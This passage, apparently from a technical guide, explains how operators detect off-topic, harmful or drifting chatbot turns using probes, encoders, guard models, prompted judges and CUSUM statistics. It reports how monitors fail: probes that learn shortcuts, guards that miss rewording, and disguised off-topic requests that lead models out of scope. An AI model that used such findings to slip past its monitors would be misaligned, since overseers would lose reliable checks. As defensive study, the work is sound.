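The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. For a single turn, its gradient is (p − y)x with respect to w and p − y with respect to b, so the weights move most when the prediction is furthest from the label.

To illustrate one update with a two-entry vector, suppose the reply with the cocktail recipe has x = (2, −1) and y = 1, and that w and b start at zero. The score is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With a step size of 0.5, the update gives w = (0.5, −0.25) and b = 0.25. The reply's score rises to σ(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = σ(1.5) = 0.82, and its loss falls to 0.20.

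The update also changes the scores of turns outside the training data. The score of a correct explanation of a deductible at (−1, 2) drops from 0.5 to σ(−0.75) = 0.32, as it should. But the score of a turn that states a false physiotherapy limit, at (−1, 1), also drops, to σ(−0.5) = 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 would not flag it. The training data has no example of that fault, and the turn happens to lie on the acceptable side of the boundary.

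A high score on the training data is weak evidence that a probe works, because a linear probe on hidden states with 4,096 entries can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 turns (barring coincidences such as the hidden states of several turns lying on one line).

A developer can train a separate probe for each kind of fault. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses one logistic probe per kind of harm and takes the highest of their scores. Combining probes this way raises the false alarm rate. If three probes each independently flag 5% of acceptable turns, the combination flags about 14%.

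Probes can also be larger networks. Those in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as a linear probe on one hidden state but under 0.2% as many as the Llama model they probe. They detected harmful content with an F1 of 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others.

### Text encoders

A text encoder is a language model that produces an embedding instead of a reply. A developer can turn one into a classifier by adding an output layer much like the probe above and training the whole network on labelled turns, so that the embedding changes to suit the task. The classifier needs only the text, so it works with any chatbot.

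If the rule never changes, the encoder doesn't need it as input, because the labels already reflect it. An off-topic check for many different assistants needs both the system prompt and the message. Chua and colleagues write this check as a function F(S, U) of the two texts, and they trained their classifiers on synthetic data. The developer can encode the two texts separately or together.

With separate encoding, the network computes one embedding for the rule and another for the message, then compares them using a simple formula or a small output layer. The operator can compute the rule's embedding once and store it. The NeMo Guardrails toolkit similarly embeds each prompt and looks for the closest matches among stored forms of user requests (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, *OneShield*, 2025). The weakness is that each text becomes a single list of numbers before the comparison. "Discuss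 dental cover" and "Never discuss dental cover" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings, although they require opposite verdicts on a question about dentists.

With joint encoding, the developer combines the rule and the message into one input, so the network can relate words in one to words in the other at every layer. This gives it a better chance of accounting for "never". But it has to process every pair separately. Checking 1,000 messages against 50 rules takes 1,050 runs with separate encoding and 50,000 with joint encoding. An insurer with a single system prompt needs about 1,000 runs either way, so it has little reason to choose separate encoding, which makes the weaker comparison.

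OneShield, IBM's system, uses a set of small classifiers for particular risks. They run in parallel, so the total delay is that of the slowest one. Each takes a sentence or paragraph as input, which is enough to detect an off-topic recipe but not to detect that an assistant has answered nine questions about the wrong plan.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to read a conversation and write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Operators can also get a score from it. If h is the guard's final hidden state, and wᵤ and wₛ are the output weights for "unsafe" and "safe", the probability of "unsafe" when those are the only two options is σ((wᵤ − wₛ) · h). This has the same form as a linear probe on h, but fine-tuning has also changed the layers that produce h.

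Fine-tuning doesn't always require many labels. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, 385 of them unsafe. Kim also tried a shorter input that listed only the user's messages, reducing the average conversation from about 3,200 tokens to 173. With hyphenated lists, the recall of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on attacks spread over several turns rose from 55% to 94%, but the recall of Meta's Llama Guard fell from 75% to 24%. With numbered lists, Qwen3Guard's recall was only 34%.

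Hyphens probably wouldn't matter so much if the model were judging what the users wanted. The figures also cover only recall, and a model that flagged everything would have 100% recall. The compressed version leaves out the assistant's replies, so it can't be used to detect hallucinations or sales pitches in them.

Most guard models have a fixed list of categories, such as violence or fraud, and do badly on anything else. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) tested several guards on DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules such as "Never use emojis". The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 6 of the 267 violations (2%), even though its input included the rules. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built for custom rules, caught 69%, and GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI, caught 75%.

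### Written rules in place of labels

GPT-5.2 acted as a prompted judge in that test. To change a judge's standard, the operator only has to edit the written rule.

A prompted judge takes its standard from a written rule rather than from normal conversations or labels, so it belongs to neither of the two families. Like a one-class detector, it can be used before anyone has collected bad examples, but it should not flag the first customer who writes in Spanish, since no rule forbids Spanish. It can miss faults that no rule covers. For example, it would have passed the stories that Olive, the Woolworths assistant, told about its mother, unless Woolworths had already barred the assistant from posing as a person.

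Prompted judges do depend on labels, but people other than the operator produce them. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal tool for applying policies, by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. In October 2025 the company released open models based on the same approach, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which infer a policy from labelled examples and never receive it as input. The new models take the policy and the content together, reason in writing and give a verdict. The operator supplies the taxonomy, definitions and thresholds, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*.

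In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the same model before fine-tuning and 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy, so an operator can't rely on it as a record of why the model reached its verdict.

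*CourtGuard* (2026) objects that gpt-oss-safeguard ties an operator to one underlying model. It proposes a system that can run on any model, in which several agents debate a case and support their arguments with passages retrieved from the policy.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of these judges so far. It has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations, and models must list every rule that the conversation broke. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restates everything in an invented framework's terms, so that models can't rely on what they learned about safety in training.

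| Share of conversations with a perfect list | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5's 54% on the first level understates its accuracy on individual rules, because the score counts only perfect lists. With 16 rules and independent errors, a judge that decides 96% of rules correctly gets the whole list right only 52% of the time. The improvement in the last row is more useful to an operator. Zhang and colleagues grouped each rule with its relevant exceptions and conditions and asked about one rule at a time, so the model did not have to work out how the rules fitted together. An insurer could do the same, but a policy of 30 rules would take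 30 calls per conversation.

### A separate classifier for each fault

Written rules help only if a judge can tell from the text that a turn breaks them. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (April 2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues looked inside the model instead, using a method they call hidden state forensics to detect jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules), hallucinations and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training).

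They first ran normal and abnormal examples through a model and kept the layers where the average hidden states of the two groups pointed in the most different directions. A five-layer neural network then classified each input from the last token's hidden states at those layers. A lighter version used only the number of entries in each layer that exceeded a cut-off. The procedure was the same for all three faults, but each fault needed its own classifier and its own labels:

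| Fault | Normal training examples | Abnormal training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 400 | 400 | 97.4% |
| Hallucination | 1,600 | 1,600 | 82.7% |
| Backdoor | 800 | 800 | 92.0% |

The averages cover four models and several settings. Hallucination was the hardest fault to detect. On TruthfulQA, whose questions came with no background text, even the fuller version's accuracy fell to 68%.

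That makes 5,600 labelled examples for three faults. To catch recipes, false limits and sales pitches this way, an insurer would presumably need hundreds of examples of each, and a new batch whenever it discovered a new fault. It would also have to retrain the classifiers for a different chatbot, since each classifier takes its input from the layers of a particular model.

Zhou and colleagues tested the jailbreak classifiers on two unfamiliar collections of jailbreaks, where the fuller version scored between 91% and 100%. They did not try a jailbreak classifier on hallucinations, and they accept that different threats may need separate classifiers. They also suggest fitting a detector only to normal hidden states, as Pan did, but did not test this.

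The jailbreak result has a weakness because all the normal requests came from one collection, Alpaca-GPT4, and all the attacks came from others. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising which collection a request came from.

### Learning the wrong feature

A classifier learns whichever feature best separates the training labels, whether or not the labellers intended it. Suppose a hidden state has one entry for topic (1 for off-topic, −1 for on-topic) and one for style (3 for brusque, −3 for polite). In a balanced training set, every off-topic message happens to be brusque and every on-topic message polite. Each training update is proportional to the entries, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 1 to 3, and can be written as c and 3c, with c positive. For a polite but off-topic recipe request, w · x = c − 9c = −8c, so the classifier accepts it as on-topic. Training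 accuracy is still 100%, so the developer has no sign of the problem.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines to detect harmful requests from the final hidden states of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. These probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but probes of the same kind caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

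Wang and colleagues then rewrote the harmful requests to be harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly, so they flagged most of them as harmful. When the harmless versions were reworded, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually scoring above 95%.

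Wang and colleagues conclude that probes pick up shallow patterns instead of harmfulness. Their experiment shows this only for probes trained on data like theirs, in which harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so source and label coincided as style and topic do in the example above. The hidden states may well contain better information that the probes did not need to fit the training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) offers some support for this. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, its probes clearly beat classifiers that used only the words. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

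Larger models take shortcuts too. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy. A guard that applies the policy should then change its verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B did so 36% of the time, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, and 82% for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Just reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 points. Li and colleagues infer that fine-tuning weakened its ability to reason about policies. That is plausible, but they did not test the model DynaGuard-8B was fine-tuned from. With the full policy, DynaGuard-8B outperformed Qwen3-4B without written reasoning, with an F1 of 57% compared with 27%.

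Zhang and colleagues found in SafePyramid that even GPT-5.5 sometimes matched keywords, flagging a chatbot for a claim that the chatbot had only attributed to someone else or had denied.

One remedy is to build training data in which the shortcut fails. Feng and colleagues paired the same record of an AI agent's behaviour with different policies, so that it was a violation under one and acceptable under another. A model can't classify both cases correctly from the record alone. The researchers also changed the behaviour while keeping the policy fixed. Their 8-billion-parameter guard was 89.5% accurate on their own test set, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers built, the new guard scored 76.8% and DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1%. The method seems to help, but each guard outperformed the other only on its own developers' test set.

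### Running costs and access

Probes need by far the least extra computation, because they use hidden states the chatbot has already computed. Zhou and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.3% to 11.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, this came to 3 to 5 milliseconds per text.

In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) timed larger detectors on four A100 chips. Their own model, from the bank Capital One, predicts how hard each rule will be to apply and writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones. It is separate from Feng and colleagues' guard of the same name. The F1 scores below are averages over five public safety tests and one test with policies that were not in the model's training data.

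| Detector | Seconds per example | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.8 | 74.6% |
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 2.3 | 83.3% |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 6.7 | 83.9% |
| Capital One's AdaGuard, no reasoning | 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Capital One's AdaGuard, reasoning on hard rules | 7.5 | 90.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 8.1 | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 63.0 | 82.0% |
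| Gemma 4 26B, a general model with a prompt | 3.9 | 90.3% |

Extra reasoning helped very little here. It raised AdaGuard's score by one point but nearly tripled the delay, and high effort made gpt-oss-safeguard-20b worse. It may help more with complicated policies, since in SafePyramid greater effort helped GPT-5.5 mainly with exceptions and invented frameworks. Gemma, which had no special training as a guard, matched AdaGuard's best score in about half the time, although it is a larger model and may need more memory. Li and colleagues speed up their guard by having it reason in about ten hidden states instead of words. It runs roughly 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

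Only probes require access to the chatbot's internals. A company that rents a closed model could run a small open model over the transcript and probe that instead, but it would have to pay for the extra model. A probe may still work after the chatbot's model is upgraded. *Linear Probes Transfer* reports that probes trained on a base model kept similar AUROCs on two successors. However, a threshold set on one data set did not work on another, so the operator would still need labelled turns from its own traffic to set a new threshold.

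Operators can combine small, fast detectors with slower ones that need more computing. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers with high recall over all the content and passes only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. If a first classifier passed 5% of turns to a judge that took 8 seconds, the judge would add an average delay of 0.4 seconds per turn. But the judge can't catch bad turns that the first classifier misses. A first stage with 95% recall and a judge that catches 90% of the bad turns it receives would together catch about 86%. Lowering the first stage's threshold would raise that figure, but would also send the judge more harmless turns.

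## Detecting off-topic requests and topic drift

Chua and colleagues define "off-topic" by how a message relates to the system prompt, so no single list of forbidden messages would work for every assistant.

A supervised classifier trained on many pairs of system prompts and messages can work for a new assistant without retraining, because it takes the system prompt as input. A one-class detector learns the scope only from one assistant's normal messages, so the developer must refit it for each new assistant, and it may flag permitted but rare requests. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which uses only in-scope data to reject out-of-scope requests, warns that false rejections may be more common for some topics and groups of users. For example, an insurer's assistant could wrongly reject questions from members with rare illnesses.

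### Training on generated pairs

A new assistant has no user traffic, so its developer has no off-topic messages to label. In 2024, Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) had a language model write the messages instead.

They began by describing what the detector should catch, including difficult cases such as very short messages, other languages and attempts to get around the scope. They then had GPT-4o write system prompts, with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. They varied the domain, length and style, added random seed words and adjusted the model's randomness settings. This produced more than two million pairs of prompts and messages, half of them off-topic. Nobody had to label the pairs, because GPT-4o had been told to write each message as either on-topic or off-topic. They used about 17,000 pairs to train and tune two small text encoders,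 one that reads the prompt and message jointly and one that encodes them separately.

They tested these and several simpler detectors on 17,201 generated pairs:

| Detector | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoder, trained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Separate encoder, trained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
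| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The detector in the last row flags a message whose embedding has a low cosine similarity to the system prompt's. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This is a crude test, since a relevant question may have little in common with the instruction. For example, "I broke my wrist in Lisbon, what now?" doesn't much resemble "You help members understand their cover", though it is relevant to it.

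Still, the F1 of 0.59 makes cosine similarity look worse than it is. The detector flagged too little, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.42. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 would allow an F1 of about 0.81 at the best threshold. The nearest-neighbour result also doesn't show how well one-class detection works, because that detector used examples from both classes, three on-topic and three off-topic, compared with thousands of labels for the trained encoders.

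GPT-4o mini, which was given no training pairs, performed almost as well as the joint encoder but raised more false alarms. On a balanced test set, the precision and recall in the table imply that GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged about 5% of acceptable messages and the joint encoder about 1%. The encoder also needs little compute, taking 0.03 seconds per pair on a Tesla T4, a modest graphics chip.

GPT-4o generated both the training and test pairs, so Chua and colleagues also tested the joint encoder on pairs written by other models. Its F1 was 0.99 on 326 pairs from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.96 on 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B. The encoder had therefore learned more than patterns specific to GPT-4o. But a model asked for an off-topic message may tend to write an obvious one, such as a request for a Python program sent to a healthcare assistant, and using a different model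 to generate the pairs would not fix that.

Both encoders did worse on JailbreakBench, an independent collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The joint encoder's F1 fell to 0.72 and the separate encoder's to 0.83, reversing their ranking. The joint encoder can relate any word in one text to any word in the other, which may have let it fit the generated pairs too closely. However, this is an odd test of scope, because the researchers paired each prompt with a random system prompt, so most of the harmless prompts were probably off-topic too. If the test counted those prompts as acceptable, it penalised detectors for correctly flagging them.

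GovTech has used the off-topic detector internally since September 2024, usually with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. The published scores all come from generated messages and public benchmarks, so they don't show how well the detector works on real messages from civil servants or citizens.

### A test on real queries

Lakara and colleagues tested on real messages from users of a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. Human annotators judged 46 of the 200 test queries off-topic.

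The trained detector, a version of Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, had a macro F1 of 0.66, clearly better than the 0.44 for flagging nothing. Its accuracy was 0.76, one point lower than for flagging nothing. Neither score shows how many off-topic queries the detector caught.

The two scores together do, at least roughly. An accuracy of 0.76 means 48 errors. If the detector caught c of the 46 off-topic queries, it missed 46 − c, so the other c + 2 errors were false alarms. Only c = 21 or c = 22 gives a macro F1 that rounds to 0.66. The same arithmetic works for the other detectors:

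| Detector | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Off-topic queries caught (of 46) | Acceptable queries flagged (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained | 0.76 | 0.66 | about 22 | about 24 |
| Nomic text encoder, trained | 0.73 | 0.54 | about 9 | about 17 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.72 | 0.45 | about 2 | about 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

The best detector missed more than half of the off-topic queries, and more than half of its alarms were false. Its F1 on the off-topic class was about 0.47, which is the figure to compare with GovTech's 0.99.

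The share of off-topic messages explains little of this gap. Off-topic messages made up 50% of GovTech's test and 23% of JPMorgan's, but at JPMorgan's share, the joint encoder's precision would fall only from 99% to about 97% if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. The amount of training data may matter more, since Lakara and colleagues trained on 500 queries.

The origin of those queries probably matters too, because the 250 acceptable ones were real and the 250 off-topic ones were synthetic. A detector could do well in training by recognising machine-written text, which would not help on a test set in which every query is real.

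Lakara and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the synthetic queries more realistic. One language model wrote off-topic queries, and a second received a real and a synthetic query and had to identify the synthetic one and give reasons. An optimiser then used the reasons to rewrite the first model's instructions, and the cycle repeated. When they instead trained the detector on queries from a single pass, its macro F1 was only 0.45, which implies that it caught one or two of the 46. The more realistic queries therefore increased the number caught about tenfold, which is good evidence that style had been misleading the detector, though some of the problem may well have remained.

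The real queries may also have been harder. Lakara and colleagues give no examples, but a company treasurer seems more likely to ask about a neighbouring bank product than about Python. GPT-5.2's result also suggests this. It flagged about 4% of the off-topic queries and 8% of the acceptable ones, and a model that capable would not miss an obviously off-topic request, such as one for a cocktail recipe. The annotators probably drew a boundary that GPT-5.2's instructions, written by another language model, did not make clear. A developer who wants a detector to apply such a boundary has to describe it in detail or label examples on both sides.

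### Requests worded to look in scope

Users can also disguise an off-topic request as an in-scope one. To test whether assistants notice, Lei and colleagues counted the assistants' own refusals instead of adding a separate detector. In English, each of their 21 assistants received 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. A language model then reworded the exam questions for each assistant to resemble its usual requests while still asking for the same answer.

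The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean, 2AR / (A + R), of A, the share of in-scope questions that the assistant accepts, and R, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. An assistant that refuses everything (A = 0) or answers everything (R = 0) therefore scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of in-scope questions and refused 69.7% of plain off-topic questions but only 4.2% of disguised ones. Its R is therefore 37.0% and its score is 53.9%.

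| Model (English) | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 94% | 18% | 64% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97% |

In Lei and colleagues' results, the average failure rate for the first three models rose from 12.24% on plain questions to 82.96% on disguised ones. They mistakenly state the second figure as 70.72%, which is the increase in percentage points.

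These three are open models. The disguise barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1, so language models can avoid this weakness. Both models date from 2025, and no results for their successors seem to have been published. A business that runs a small open model to save money has more reason to worry, since Llama 3.1 8B refused 25% of plain questions but under 2% of disguised ones.

A reminder helped some of the weaker models. When the researchers added a line after the user's message telling the model to return to its system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B refused 85% of disguised questions and still accepted 98% of in-scope ones. With Gemma 3 27B, the same line reduced acceptance of in-scope questions from 74% to 37%. Telling the model to restate the request in its shortest form before responding raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions to 37%. A developer could presumably also have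 a model shorten requests this way before a separate detector scores them.

Rewording off-topic questions to disguise them should also weaken one-class detectors. Lei and colleagues plot questions for a medical-scheduling assistant in two dimensions and show that rewording moves the centre of the off-topic questions towards the in-scope ones. If rewording has the same effect in the space a one-class detector uses, it will shrink the distances the detector relies on.

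Once an assistant has answered one off-topic question, it can become more likely to answer another. In a follow-up with a human-resources assistant, the researchers began each conversation with a disguised question that the model was known to answer, then asked another off-topic question. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. Gemma 3 27B still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 74% to 23%. A missed off-topic question therefore deserves more attention than its answer alone would warrant, because it can make the assistant easier to lead off topic for the rest of the conversation.

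### Comparing each turn with earlier ones

A conversation can also leave its subject gradually. Detectors of topic drift usually measure the distance between two turns as d(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b), where a and b are the turns' embeddings. The distance is 0 when the embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating long dialogues, uses the distance between the opening and turn t as its drift score.

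If eₜ is the embedding of turn t, the detector can compare it with:

- the opening turn, d(e₁, eₜ)
- the previous turn, d(eₜ₋₁, eₜ)
- a running average, d(mₜ₋₁, eₜ), where mₜ = (1 − β)mₜ₋₁ + βeₜ and β sets how much weight the newest turn gets

Suppose every turn rotates the embedding by 15 degrees in the same direction. After six turns, the embedding is at right angles to the opening, so its distance from the opening is 1. The distance from the previous turn is only 0.03 at every step, too small to trigger any sensible threshold. With β = 0.5, the distance from the running average settles at about 0.13.

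Comparison with the opening is the most sensitive to slow drift, but it also picks up ordinary progress. A member may ask about a broken wrist, then the claim form, then how to change their bank details, all of which the insurer wants its assistant to handle. The opening may also be a poor reference point if it is only "Hi, quick question". Comparison with the previous turn suits abrupt changes, and comparison with the running average is a compromise between the two.

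These distances reflect meaning more than tone. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), a set of conversations that deliberately change tone, the first and last responses still had an average similarity of 0.852. A detector that uses these distances could easily miss an assistant that becomes sarcastic while explaining the same deductible.

Measures of topic drift also ignore scope. A conversation that stays on margaritas from start to finish has not drifted, even if the system prompt doesn't cover them. For an operator who cares about scope, it makes more sense to score every turn against the system prompt, as GovTech's detector does, and then look for a pattern in the scores.

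### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM, the 1954 method mentioned earlier, can find such a pattern. If sₜ is the off-topic score of turn t, it keeps a running total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k), starting from G₀ = 0

The allowance k is a little higher than the score of a typical acceptable turn. Each turn that scores above k increases the total Gₜ, and each turn that scores below k decreases it, but never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a limit h.

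In this invented conversation, the threshold for a single turn is 0.5, k is 0.30 and h is 0.60.

| Turn | Member's message | Score s | s − k | Total G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many physiotherapy sessions does my plan cover? | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | Which exercises should I do between sessions? | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Is swimming good for a bad back? | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Which pools near me are quiet in the mornings? | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
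| 5 | What should I eat before an early swim? | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 6 | And what's a good breakfast for afterwards? | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

No message reaches 0.5, but the total passes 0.60 at the sixth turn. If the member had asked about pools and then returned to physiotherapy with a message scoring 0.10, the total would have dropped from 0.33 to 0.13. Without the allowance, six ordinary turns at 0.10 would also add up to 0.60, and every long conversation would eventually trigger an alarm.

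*SafeDream* (2026) uses the same method for attacks that users spread over several turns, where the risk score of any one turn is weak and noisy. It converts each risk score r to log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), which gives extreme scores more weight, so 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Its allowance is the average for harmless conversations. This is risky in long conversations because random variation then raises the total about as often as it lowers it, and a total that can't go below zero will eventually reach the limit by chance. A higher allowance makes the total tend to fall back towards zero.

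The limit h trades false alarms against delay. At h = 0.30 the alarm in the example would come at turn 4, when the member might still have returned to the subject, and at 0.80 it would not have come by turn 6. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the general rule as an alarm time:

τ = the first t at which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

Here Z₁, …, Zₜ are the scores so far, W is any statistic computed from them, such as the CUSUM total, and b is a limit chosen to control false alarms. The simplest theory treats the scores as independent, which Xie considers unrealistic for language models. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, and users adapt to what they read. Runs of high scores may therefore be more common in harmless conversations than the theory predicts, so an operator should set b using whole conversations rather than shuffled turns.

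Short conversations are a further difficulty. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* examined this for drops in accuracy, with each answer marked right or wrong. For a simple alarm on the average of the last W turns, pooled over m conversations, the smallest detectable drop is

δ = (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW)

where α is the false alarm rate, β is here the chance of detection, the z values come from the bell curve, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop. For a starting accuracy of 0.8, a 20-turn window, 5% false alarms and 80% detection, δ is about 0.24 with one conversation and 0.10 with six. Real monitors check repeatedly, which makes the task harder. In simulations of 100-turn conversations, the detectors needed a drop of about 0.5 to catch it 80% of the time in a single conversation, 0.2 with six pooled conversations and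 0.1 with 18.

Topic scores may be less noisy than right-or-wrong marks, so these figures don't carry over directly. But few people talk to their insurer's chatbot for even 20 turns. An operator could pool conversations to detect that an update has made the assistant more likely to drift off topic, but not to identify which member is getting breakfast advice.

### When the user changes the subject

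A jump in the distance between turns shows that the subject has changed, but the operator also needs to know who changed it and whether the new subject is allowed.

| | New subject in scope | New subject out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| User changes it | A normal request, which the assistant should answer | An off-topic request, which the assistant should decline |
| Model changes it | A reply that doesn't address the question | An off-topic reply |

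Only the top-left cell involves no fault, and it is probably the most common case. A member who has finished with physiotherapy can reasonably ask about dental cover. A detector that measures distance from the start of the conversation should then measure from the dental question instead, which requires it to detect that the user has moved on.

In the Netflix study *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can detect a change of topic without special training. They joined the opening turns of two unrelated conversations, so they knew where the topic changed. For each user message, a model had to choose "pivot" (a new topic) or "refine" (more on the same topic) and list the earlier turns that were still relevant. The correct list at a pivot is empty, and the over-carry rate is the share of pivots at which the model listed any turns.

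The material consisted of 625 joined conversations from TopiOCQA, a set of factual questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and 330 from Multi-Session Chat (MSC), in which people chat as invented characters. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Pivot F1, factual | Over-carry, factual | Pivot F1, chat | Over-carry, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.3% | 0.763 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.6% | 0.703 | 10.9% |
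| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 | 0.4% | 0.713 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.2% | 0.618 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.612 | 44.6% | 0.812 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 88.2% | 0.548 | 94.5% |

Mistral 7B, the weakest of the ten models, had a pivot F1 of 0.214 on the factual set, about what a model would get by calling every message a pivot. GPT-4o mini recognised pivots in chat better than any other model in the table but still listed old turns as relevant at every pivot. A model that recognises a new subject may therefore keep using the old one. In an insurance chat, for example, it might apply the physiotherapy limit to a question about dentistry.

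Models detected a change of topic more accurately when it began with an explicit signal such as "switching gears", which raised F1 on chat from 0.548 to 0.774 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.763 to 0.861 for o3. The researchers also moved the change from the second user message to as late as the twentieth. Most models were worse at detecting later changes, especially models that do not reason before answering. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

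Joined conversations have sharper topic breaks than real ones. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their two labels can't represent partial changes of subject. For example, "Does the same limit apply to dental?" introduces a new topic but can't be understood without the old one. The test also lacks slow drifts like the one from physiotherapy to breakfast. If a pivot detector treats each small step in such a drift as a legitimate new topic, the reference point moves with the conversation and the drift score never builds up.

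Scoring each turn against the system prompt avoids most of this. The dental question gets a low off-topic score whatever came before it, so the CUSUM total falls without any need to detect a pivot. The detector still needs the earlier turns as context to resolve what "the same limit" refers to.

### When the model wanders

The model may also lose its way while the user stays on the subject. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked whether this gets steadily worse. They studied departure from a goal, which is broader than departure from a topic, and used GPT-4.1 as the reference for staying on course. At each turn they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next tokens:

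Dₜ = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

This sum over the possible tokens y is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where q is the tested model's probability for each token and p is GPT-4.1's. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and large if the tested model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under GPT-4.1.

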